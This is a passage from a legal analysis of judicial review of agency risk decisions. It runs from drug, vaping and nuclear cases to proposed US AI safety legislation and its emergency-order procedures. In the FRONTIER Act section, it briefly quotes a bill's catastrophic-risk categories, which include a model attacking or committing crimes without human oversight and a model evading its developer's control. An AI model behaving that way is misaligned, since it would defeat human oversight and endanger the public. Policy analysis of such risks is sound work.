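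Democratic-led states sued in Washington State over the restrictions FDA kept on mifepristone in 2023. On the day of the Texas ruling, the Washington judge ordered FDA not to reduce access in 17 states and the District of Columbia. He ruled for FDA on the merits in July 2025. But in October 2025, a judge in Hawaii held that FDA had not adequately justified the same restrictions, and left them in force while the agency reconsidered. A federal judge in Virginia also found the justification insufficient in July 2026, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge says certain abortion drug restrictions are unlawful* (2026).

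Newer evidence supports at least part of this challenge. *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a randomized trial of the form that patients must sign. Patients who had read and signed the form knew no more about medication abortion than patients tested before they read it. This result gives FDA a reason to reconsider the form, but a judge reviewing the 2023 decision would still have to look at what FDA knew then.

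### The position in December 2026

Louisiana is now trying to end mail delivery of mifepristone, which it says undermines its abortion ban. KFF's *Louisiana v. FDA* (2026) explains that the case had reached the Supreme Court by May 2026. The justices blocked any change to access until the case returns to them, so a Louisiana win in the Fifth Circuit would not immediately change access. Law360's *FDA, Drugmakers Urge 5th Circ. To Allow Abortion Pill By Mail* reports that FDA sided with the manufacturers, arguing that restoring in-person dispensing would disrupt its own safety review. At a hearing in September, Fifth Circuit judges questioned whether Louisiana had standing.

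In Texas, Judge Reed O'Connor has paused a separate lawsuit that seeks to revoke mifepristone's approval nationwide. *Judge Pauses Case to Stop Abortion Pills Until After Election* (Ertelt, 2026), an article on an anti-abortion news site, reports that the pause lasts until at least December 1. Missouri, Kansas and Idaho have another case, which they joined before the doctors lost at the Supreme Court. A court transferred it from Texas to Missouri in 2025.

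In April 2025 the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, reported that insurance claims showed serious harm in about 11 percent of mifepristone patients, compared with less than 0.5 percent on the drug's label. Critics objected that the center had not named its data source, had not published in a peer-reviewed journal and had defined serious harm too broadly. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered FDA's review later that year. Perrone (2026), in *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue into next year*, reports that FDA expected to finish its own safety study by mid-December 2026 and to report on it by March 2027. It will then decide whether to change the restrictions on the drug.

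### Flavored vapes and the limits of a judge's role

In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court reviewed FDA's refusal to let companies sell dessert- and fruit-flavored e-cigarette liquids. The tobacco statute requires FDA to refuse a new product unless the maker shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". FDA had to weigh the chance that sweet flavors would help adult smokers quit against the chance that they would attract teenagers. It wanted good evidence that these flavors helped smokers more than tobacco flavor did, and found the companies' evidence inadequate.

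The justices rejected the Fifth Circuit's view that FDA had misled the companies about what studies they would need, because the refusals were consistent enough with its earlier guidance. Justice Sotomayor added that FDA had reasonably been flexible about the form of the evidence while keeping to the statutory standard (Howe, 2025, *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*). But the Court sent one issue back because FDA had told companies that their marketing plans would be important and then had not considered them, according to Convenience Store News.

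The Fifth Circuit ruled against FDA for accepting too little evidence about mifepristone and for how the agency demanded more evidence about vaping products. The rulings are consistent because the vaping case was mainly about whether FDA had given manufacturers fair warning of what evidence it would require. But in both cases, the court gave its own view of how FDA should have handled the evidence more weight than the Supreme Court's usual approach allows.

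A judge can compare an agency's decision with its statute, its own scientists' findings, its usual practice and what it told applicants, without deciding how dangerous a product is. Korman did this when he asked why FDA treated 17-year-olds differently from 18-year-olds, and the Supreme Court did it when it asked about the marketing plans FDA had not read. A judge who finds new studies, or decides how many changes one trial must cover, has started doing the agency's work. The distinction is less clear when the agency's explanation is itself a scientific claim, as with the second Plan B pill. The judge then has to understand the evidence well enough to tell whether the agency addressed it, but can still let the agency choose between two reasonable conclusions.

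If FDA restores the in-person dispensing requirement for mifepristone in 2027, a court could ask why the agency no longer accepts its earlier safety findings, a change that *Fox* requires it to explain. The court could also ask whether FDA counted every emergency-room visit as a serious complication, and whether officials chose the result before the study was finished. If FDA has good answers, the court should uphold the restriction even if another competent study found the mailed pills safe.

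## Small or unquantified chances of catastrophe

Some harms have never happened, so agencies can't count past cases the way FDA could count deaths among the millions of people who had taken mifepristone. Engineers can sometimes estimate the probability of such a harm, for instance by combining the failure rates of the pumps and valves in a nuclear reactor. Other harms, such as a terrorist attack on the reactor, are plausible, but nobody can estimate their probability. Critics also sometimes imagine disasters without evidence or a coherent account of how they could happen. Courts expect agencies to consider harms with a low estimated probability and let them dismiss imagined disasters, but they disagree about plausible harms whose probability nobody can estimate.

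Most of the decisions arose under NEPA, the environmental study law at issue in *Baltimore Gas*. An agency must prepare a full environmental impact statement for a major action that significantly affects the environment. It can write a shorter assessment instead if it shows that the action will have no significant effect, and it may ignore harms that are "remote and speculative".

### Reactor accidents

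The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, put the worst reactor accidents in "Class 9". In a 1975 case, estimates of their probability ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. A citizens' group argued that the possible damage made the risk very real and accused the Commission of considering only the low probability. The D.C. Circuit declined to equate risk with either severity or probability alone, and it upheld the Commission's general discussion of both (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975).

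After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, agencies found it harder to dismiss unlikely catastrophes. The Limerick nuclear plant is near Philadelphia, and the NRC expected about seven million people to live within 50 miles of it by 2000. The agency studied severe accidents there but refused to consider design changes that would limit the damage, relying on a policy statement that existing plants posed "no undue risk". In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, the Third Circuit (1989) held that the NRC had to consider the changes. The court doubted that one policy could settle the question for every plant, because the same accident does more harm near a city than in open country.

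The NRC's lawyers also argued that severe accidents were remote and speculative. The agency had not made that finding itself, so under *Chenery* the argument came too late. The finding would have been hard to defend because the NRC had spent $50 million studying severe accidents. One commissioner had cited an agency estimate that an accident at least as bad as Three Mile Island had an even chance of happening within 20 years. An NRC staff paper shows that the Commission then asked its staff to explore definitions of "remote and speculative".

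The D.C. Circuit interpreted the phrase strictly in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Because the government had never opened a permanent repository, plants were keeping most of their spent fuel in pools of water. The NRC had concluded that they could safely do this for 60 years after a plant's license expired, instead of 30. Fuel exposed to air can catch fire, but the NRC considered such fires so unlikely that it did not examine their consequences. Chief Judge Sentelle (2012) held that an agency may skip that step only if the probability is effectively zero. Otherwise it must "put the weights on both sides of the scale" by considering both probability and consequences.

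An agency that knows only the probability of a catastrophe can't calculate the expected loss. A one-in-a-million annual chance of $10 billion in damage costs $10,000 a year on average, while the same chance of $10 trillion in damage costs $10 million a year.

Sentelle also rejected the NRC's reassurance about leaks. Earlier leaks from the pools had done little harm to health, but he reasoned that this might have been "sheer luck", and the agency had not examined what another 30 years of storage could do. He left the conclusion to the NRC, writing that its judgment would deserve considerable deference once it had weighed probability against consequences. The NRC redid the analysis, and the D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld it.

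### Terrorism and sabotage

In *Limerick*, the Third Circuit let the NRC leave sabotage out of its study. The agency's staff had said that estimating the risk was beyond the state of the art. An expert answered that the NRC had data to work with, because insiders had committed at least 11 acts of sabotage between 1971 and 1981. The court deferred to the agency because the challengers had not proposed a meaningful method of assessing the risk. The expert's figure is about one act a year, but it does not show how often sabotage would cause a serious release of radiation, which is the harder part of the estimate.

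The Ninth Circuit took a different view after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A utility wanted to store spent fuel in dry casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California, and the NRC refused to consider a terrorist attack on them, partly because it could not quantify the risk. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the court held that the agency could assess the risk qualitatively if it could not quantify it. The court also found the NRC's efforts to strengthen security at nuclear plants inconsistent with its position that an attack was too speculative to consider.

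In 2009 the Third Circuit refused to follow that decision in a case about the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey. It reasoned that NEPA covers only effects with a reasonably close causal connection to the agency's decision, and that a terrorist's crime breaks the connection. It added that the NRC had already found that the effects of sabotage would be no worse than those of severe accidents.

The Ninth Circuit has the better argument on quantification. Leaving out a risk because nobody can measure it has the same effect as setting it to zero, and the NRC plainly did not believe the risk was zero. The Third Circuit's causal argument is stronger, and *Seven County* has probably strengthened it by requiring courts to defer when an agency declines to study the effects of other people's actions. Neither approach made much practical difference at Diablo Canyon, where the NRC wrote a new assessment,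 found no significant effect, and won when the case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 2011.

### Liquefied natural gas by rail

Companies normally move liquefied natural gas by pipeline or truck. In 2020 the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the Department of Transportation, allowed railroads to carry it in a new type of tank car without a special permit. PHMSA did not limit the number of cars in a train or set a mandatory speed limit, although one company was planning trains of 80 cars. Environmental groups told PHMSA that 22 cars would hold as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. The comparison is somewhat misleading because burning gas releases its energy much more slowly than a bomb. PHMSA found that the rule would have no significant effect on the environment and did not prepare an impact statement.

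In *Sierra Club v. DOT*, the D.C. Circuit (2025) vacated the rule in January 2025. PHMSA had suspended the rule in 2023, and no train had ever carried gas under it. New York could sue because it had already spent $29,000 training firefighters for gas fires and expected to spend far more.

Judge Pan, writing for the court, relied on two derailments of similar tank cars. In Kansas in 2011, two cars of ethylene broke open and burned. In Louisiana in 2014, a car leaked argon, which does not burn. Pan held that two breaches in four years made a third neither remote nor speculative. Nobody was hurt in either accident, but she thought this proved little, because those trains had carried only a few such cars and no liquefied natural gas. PHMSA had required thicker tanks, but in its own comparison of three derailments, a quarter of the thicker cars had still broken open.

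PHMSA could have made a rough estimate of the risk. Its records showed three cases between 1980 and 2017 in which both the inner and outer tanks were breached, about one every 13 years. In the derailments it compared, thicker tanks had reduced punctures by about two thirds. If the new cars did equally well, breaches would return to their old rate once the new traffic was three times the old. PHMSA could have compared that rate with the harm a burning train might do in a town. Instead, it described the probability only as low.

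The Supreme Court decided *Seven County* four months later. Some of Pan's reasoning still holds after that decision, because a derailment would be a direct result of carrying the gas, while the oil drilling in *Seven County* was a separate activity. PHMSA had also written no impact statement whose scope or detail a court could defer to. But Justice Kavanaugh said judges should be most deferential when an agency decides what counts as significant, and Pan largely decided that herself. He added that a flawed study does not always justify canceling the agency's decision. If PHMSA issued the rule again with a reasoned accident estimate, it would have a much better chance of winning.

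### Black holes and particle colliders

In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop American participation in the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together. They feared it would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. The judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction cost and did not control the machine, so its participation was not a major federal action under NEPA. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit held that the remaining plaintiff lacked standing because his fear was speculative and an order against American officials would not have stopped the collider, which CERN, a European organization, was running. A court had dismissed a suit in 2001 over a collider at Brookhaven, a government laboratory in New York.

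In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2016) describes further obstacles to suing American agencies over their own experiments. The government is immune from lawsuits unless Congress has waived its immunity. One waiver allows claims for damages but not orders to stop an experiment, and damages are useless after a global disaster. The APA could support a challenge, but Congress wrote it mainly for agency rules and orders, so judges can easily decline to apply it to a laboratory.

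Johnson's main example is the Brookhaven collider, which critics thought might create "strange matter" that would crush the Earth. One analysis put the risk at no more than one in 10,000, a limit its authors later reduced to one in 100,000. Johnson calculates that a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone is equivalent to more than 700,000 certain deaths. That figure is an upper limit because the analysis did not estimate how far below one in 10,000 the true risk might be.

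The argument that the Geneva collider was safe changed several times, as Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts.

| Year | Development |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Physicists say that no collider in the foreseeable future will have enough energy to make a black hole |
| 2001 | Two teams calculate that the new collider might make them, under certain assumptions |
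| 2003 | A CERN group says that they would rapidly evaporate, a process nobody has confirmed by experiment |
| 2004 | A pioneer of the evaporation theory questions it |
| 2008 | Two physicists argue that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter, or that observations of certain stars rule out the danger |

Johnson thinks the changes to the safety argument may show that the physicists started from the answer they wanted, but scientists should also revise an argument when new theory undermines it. A leading CERN theorist did call the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion", but added that the answer always came back to cosmic rays, which have struck the Earth and the stars at very high energies for billions of years without destroying them.

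A judge cannot settle this by asking for a probability. Johnson draws on work by the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full risk is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety argument puts the chance of disaster at practically zero, but the argument has a one-in-100 chance of being wrong, and the chance of disaster if it is wrong is one in a million. The total risk is then one in 100 million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Johnson suggests error rates of one in 10 or one in 100, based on mistakes in published medical and scientific papers. Those rates may not apply to physics, and most mistakes do not reverse a paper's conclusion. The rates also do not measure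 how dangerous the experiment would be if the argument failed.

He proposes that judges who cannot evaluate the physics ask whether the experts' careers depend on the experiment, whether their community discourages dissent, and how many debatable assumptions the argument relies on. He also proposes that judges compare what the experts say about their own project with what they say about other risks. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, called the danger from the collider essentially nonexistent, but wrote of the financial crisis that experts can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest.

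Judges already use the first method when they assess witnesses, and it would help them decide how much to trust a safety claim. But it cannot measure the risk, and the collider's critics may have biases too. The second method is weaker, since a person can trust physicists more than bankers without being inconsistent. Both methods are better suited to a lawsuit in which the judge hears witnesses than to ordinary review on an administrative record. An agency could still ask the same questions itself, for instance by having outside experts check a company's claim that its product is safe.

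### When an agency restricts an activity to prevent a catastrophe

Nearly all these plaintiffs wanted the government to take the risk of catastrophe more seriously. When they won, the agency had to study the danger, but it could often then make the same decision. Pan wrote that her court had no opinion on which safety measures PHMSA should choose. A ruling that a risk is too serious to ignore therefore does not establish that it justifies a ban.

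Few courts have reviewed an agency's decision to restrict private companies because of a disaster that had not happened. The Financial Stability Oversight Council tried to restrict MetLife on that basis and lost in court, partly because it had not assessed how likely the company was to fall into financial distress.

Nuclear law gives a regulator much more power. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". In 1985 the agency issued a rule that generally required the benefits of a backfit, a safety change to an already licensed plant, to justify its cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that the NRC could never consider cost.

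Judge Mikva (1987), in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, vacated the rule but rejected the group's broader argument. He held that the NRC must determine and enforce adequate protection without considering cost, but may weigh costs against benefits when requiring safety measures beyond that level. Quoting the Benzene plurality, he added that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. The NRC issued a clearer rule in 1988, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it the next year, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

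A statute's licensing system matters as much as its wording. In a 1961 case that Mikva discussed, the Supreme Court let a company start building a reactor before regulators had found that it would be safe to operate. The company built at its own risk, because the agency might never license the reactor to operate and could not consider the money already spent. Under such a law, an agency can withhold permission until it is satisfied that the activity is safe, without first proving that an accident is likely, whereas OSHA cannot rely on such a power when it sets an exposure limit.

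But *Union of Concerned Scientists* does not settle how an agency should decide what is adequate when it cannot estimate the risk. The group also objected that the rule encouraged the NRC to rely too heavily on calculated accident probabilities, but Mikva did not rule on that argument.

### Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle

Cass Sunstein, who criticizes broad versions of the precautionary principle, proposed a narrower one in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under his anti-catastrophe principle, regulators who face a possible catastrophe and cannot assign it a reliable probability should lean toward the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. He would have them use probabilities when they can estimate them.

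Suppose a restriction would certainly cost $10 billion and prevent a possible loss of $10 trillion. Maximin favors the restriction, and a cost-benefit analyst would agree if the chance of the loss were above one in 1,000. If the restriction cost $9 trillion, maximin would still favor it, but the restriction would be worth the money only if the chance of the loss were above 90 percent. Sunstein therefore says that regulators must also consider what a precaution costs and whether it creates dangers of its own.

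The economist John Harsanyi attacked maximin in 1975. He imagined a New Yorker with a dull job who receives a much better offer in Chicago. Under maximin, the person should turn it down because the plane to Chicago might crash. The example does not fully defeat Sunstein's version, since airlines know roughly how often planes crash, but it shows why he needs limits on the rule.

In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson raised a harder problem for precaution against catastrophe in general. Someone can imagine a catastrophe from almost any activity, and another from banning it. Sunstein would exclude far-fetched dangers, but a regulator would need at least a rough idea of how likely each danger is, and that information was supposed to be missing. The best reply is that people can often tell a plausible mechanism from a fantasy without knowing whether the chance is one in 100 or one in 10,000.

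Someone still has to make that judgment. Dan Kahan and three colleagues argued in a 2006 review of Sunstein's work that experts, like everyone else, tend to form views of risk that "best express their cultural vision". Johnson quotes this passage to support his proposals.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further than Sunstein. They argue that international law obliges states to act against the possibility that AI will cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely that is. Neither that duty nor Sunstein's principle would by itself authorize a federal agency to act, because an agency's powers come from statutes. Sunstein's principle would be easiest to apply under a precautionary statute like the one in *Ethyl*, and much harder to apply under OSHA's statute as the Benzene plurality read it.

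## The legal authority an AI safety rule would rest on

Congress has never given an agency the power to approve AI models, or to block one because it might cause a catastrophe. Several bills before Congress in December 2026 would do so. Until one passes, an agency that wants to restrict a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) must rely on a law written for another purpose.

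### What the government can do now

In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies, to make developers report their largest training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, his administration then focused on winning the AI race and removing burdensome rules.

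In 2026 the administration began asking companies for safety measures without requiring them. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that shortly before June 4 Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In September companies signed voluntary commitments with the President. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

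A company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces no penalty for the breach itself. The advocacy group ARI joined other organizations in asking the Senate for binding standards because the commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could probably act against a company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it, since federal law forbids deceptive business practices. The FTC would have to show that the promise misled people, but not that the model was dangerous.

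Voluntary review also gives companies little to challenge in court. A developer that delays a release because officials are unhappy has received no order, and courts normally review only final agency action.

### Why an older statute would probably not be enough

The FTC can also forbid unfair practices, but only if a practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The word "likely" is a serious obstacle to a rule about catastrophic risk. In a case accusing LabMD, a medical laboratory, of careless data security, the FTC argued that "likely" covered any significant risk. In 2016 the Eleventh Circuit suspended the FTC's order and doubted that the word could cover a low-probability injury. Under the court's reading, a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster would not count, even if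 the disaster could kill many people.

OSHA's authority has a different limit. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Supreme Court blocked a rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested for it. The majority reasoned that OSHA may regulate the dangers of work but not general dangers that people also face at work. An AI-assisted epidemic would be a general danger.

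An agency that stretched either law to cover frontier models would almost certainly face a challenge under the major questions doctrine. AI companies are spending enormous sums, and the agency would be claiming a power it had never used over an industry that did not exist when Congress wrote the law. If the AI bills fail, a developer's lawyers will cite them against the agency, because the majority in *West Virginia* counted it against EPA that Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected similar programs.

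Agencies have more authority in their traditional fields. The FDA already reviews medical devices that use AI, and the Commerce Department can restrict exports of sensitive technology. Neither power would let an agency stop an American company from releasing a general-purpose model in the United States.

### The finding the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the first of the detailed bills. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on July 23 and its referral to two House committees. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more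 than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of these:

- The model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that is not publicly available.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

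These words would largely settle the first of the four questions for a restriction that fits them, because Congress would have named both the danger and the technology. The phrase "materially contribute" also counters an argument that defeated challengers in the Oyster Creek case, where the Third Circuit held that a terrorist's crime breaks the causal connection to the agency's decision. Under the bill, a developer could still be partly responsible for what a terrorist did with its model.

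The bill does not say how probable the harm must be. The government would cite *Ethyl*, the leaded gasoline case, in which a lesser risk of a greater harm could count as a danger. It could also cite *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case in which the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is "material" to investors depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A developer would reply that the bill uses the words "probability and magnitude" in another definition but not in its definition of "catastrophic risk". Judge Ginsburg relied on a similar omission in the 2026 soot decision. The government's reading is better, because the word "risk" already implies both probability and magnitude, but a judge would decide the point without deference. The bill lets Commerce define some terms by regulation, such as "substantial modification", but not "catastrophic risk".

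The definition that mentions probability and magnitude sets the standard for outside reviewers. The largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The organization would assess whether a developer's safeguards are "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk.

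This wording resembles the "unreasonable risk" statutes behind the pool slide and asbestos cases, but it may require less of companies. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $20 billion and it has a 10 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes, even if a $1 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster. Under the old asbestos law, EPA had to compare each possible restriction with the others. The FRONTIER Act's test compares the model's total benefits with its total risk, which favors a developer whose product is very valuable. The bill also directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, which could partly correct this.

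### Emergency orders under section 8

The bill's strongest power is in section 8, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the risk is too imminent to wait.
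2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
4. Before it lapses, the Secretary may replace it with a final order, which needs a written finding with facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

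If a developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue the final order. Because of *Chenery*, the Secretary would have to put a sound technical explanation in the order itself within a few weeks, whereas EPA spent ten years on asbestos and still lost in court.

The bill does not define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules use the phrase as the standard for suspending a contractor, and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. That is a lower standard than "more likely than not", which the rules require for a longer ban. A court would probably read section 8 the same way, because its orders are also temporary. Under that reading, the Secretary would need less proof than OSHA needed in Benzene.

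"Imminent" is likely to cause more trouble. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The Secretary could argue that a risk is present as soon as a dangerous model exists, even if an accident might be years away. On that reading, "imminent" excludes very little. A developer would argue from the word's ordinary meaning and the title "emergency orders" that the harm itself must be close. Courts usually follow a statute's own definition, but they sometimes use the ordinary meaning of the defined word to resolve a doubt. Congress could avoid the dispute by specifying whether the harm itself must be close.

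The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement. A Secretary who ignored the Under Secretary's technical advice could expect a challenge like the one to Secretary Sebelius's decision on Plan B.

Another clause may discourage the department from publishing its methods for measuring risk. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on the finding, a final order must include an assessment that applies them. In *MetLife*, Judge Collyer ruled against the Financial Stability Oversight Council because the Council had departed from its own guidance. A Secretary who publishes no methods avoids that problem but has no established procedure to cite when a judge asks how the department reached its conclusion.

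### What a court could review

Under Section 8, a provisional order is not final agency action. No court could block one before the Secretary issues a final order, so a provisional order that lapsed after 45 days without a final order might never face ordinary review. A company that disobeyed a provisional order would risk a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and people who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

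The bill preserves claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. It is less clear about whether a company can claim that the Secretary misused a valid power to punish it for its opinions. A court would probably hear that claim anyway, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must clearly state its intent to bar courts from hearing constitutional claims.

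The federal trial court in Washington, D.C., reviews final orders, and appeals go to the D.C. Circuit. The bill copies the APA's arbitrary-and-capricious test for this review, so lawyers would rely on *State Farm* and *Baltimore Gas*. Section 8 does not tell the Secretary to weigh a model's benefits. If the Secretary ignored them, a developer might argue that they were an important aspect of the problem. The government could answer that Congress required such weighing in the standard for outside reviewers but left it out of Section 8.

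Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised orders, but it would stop the government from using an older law if the Secretary failed to act or a court canceled the Secretary's order.

### The competing drafts

Other proposals use different tests. The September Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block models. The table lists the proposals for which more detail is available and the earlier decisions their wording recalls.

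| Proposal | What would stop a model | Who decides first | Closest precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary | *Ethyl*; *MetLife* on published methods |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A government blocking power, without binding federal safety standards | Federal government | The same, if the July test remains |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | Commerce Department | Benzene; the 1987 nuclear safety decision |
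| MONITOR Act | Lack of approval before release | Federal regulator | FDA decisions on drugs and vapes |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A court order against a foreseeable and imminent risk | Federal judge | *Reserve Mining* |

Trahan released the revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support. Like the SAFE and MONITOR proposals, it would leave stronger state laws in place. The July version would have overridden state rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for frontier models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the laws that version would have overridden. Leaving those laws in place would help a federal agency, because some binding rules would remain if it lost in court.

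The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet federal standards, and let the Commerce Secretary block those that seem unacceptably dangerous, Hashim and colleagues report. If the final text uses a word like "unacceptable", developers will cite the Benzene plurality to argue that some risk is acceptable and that Commerce must say how much. The government would rely instead on the 1987 decision in *Union of Concerned Scientists*, which let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforce "adequate protection" regardless of cost. But nuclear regulators work under a licensing law and had decades of engineering data.

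The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the emergency power would apply to "serious and immediate danger". If the statute uses that phrase, "immediate" will raise the same kind of difficulty as "imminent", and probably a more serious one, because it is harder to interpret as covering a model that might do harm in a few years.

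The SAFE draft would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight." Hashim and colleagues think the oversight power would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. A court applying *West Virginia* might hesitate to find such a large power in words about oversight, so Congress should explicitly authorize a ban if it wants to allow one.

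Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. A licensing requirement would probably put the agency in its strongest legal position. If the statute makes the applicant prove safety, missing evidence could count against the company, as with a new drug. The agency would still have to consider the materials it told applicants to submit, which FDA failed to do with marketing plans in the vaping case.

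Anthropic's draft would move the decision to a judge. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the draft uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but requires Commerce to petition a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The government could not rely on *Baltimore Gas* there. The closest precedent is *Reserve Mining*, where judges also weighed the evidence themselves.

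The draft also tells the court to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that it does not mention the harm of failing to block the model. A judge who had just found a risk of mass casualties would probably consider that harm anyway, but the one-sided instruction gives the developer an argument on appeal. The court procedure could help Commerce in one respect, because Commerce could probably present new evidence at the hearing, whereas an agency defending its own order is normally confined to the record. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft's wording on state laws.

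### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Courts have come closest to reviewing an AI risk finding in a dispute over military purchasing. Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked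 the full appeals court to rehear its case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The appeals ruling is somewhat encouraging for a safety regulator because the majority accepted an argument about what Anthropic could do to its models. But judges are usually reluctant to second-guess the military on security, and the government has more freedom when it chooses suppliers than when it forbids a company to sell to anyone. The case also did not test whether a model is likely to kill people or escape its developer's control. The California decision is a warning that an official who restricts a model soon after its developer criticizes the government will have to persuade a court that the danger was the real reason. Strong technical evidence would help with that.

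### Licensing and the First Amendment

A developer could also argue that a licensing law restricts speech before anyone hears it, which the First Amendment seldom allows. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software, although the government may have more room to regulate what the code does. A developer would have a harder time claiming protection for a frontier model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, because nobody reads them to learn what another person thinks. The government could more easily defend a rule aimed at a model's ability to help build weapons than one aimed at the opinions in its output.

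If a court treated the release of a model as speech, the procedure would matter as well as the evidence. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required prompt judicial review and put the burden of proof on the censor. Section 8 of the July FRONTIER Act, which can keep a provisional order out of court for 45 days, would be vulnerable under *Freedman*. Anthropic's draft would fit the decision better because Commerce would have to persuade a judge before blocking anything.

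## The evidence an AI safety rule would need

Even with clear authority from Congress, the government would have to show that its evidence supports a finding of danger and that its reasoning is sound. Suppose a new law lets the Commerce Department test frontier models before release and block any model that poses a catastrophic risk. The law uses the FRONTIER Act's thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The department issues a rule, and a developer sues.

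The department's lawyers would need evidence for three claims:
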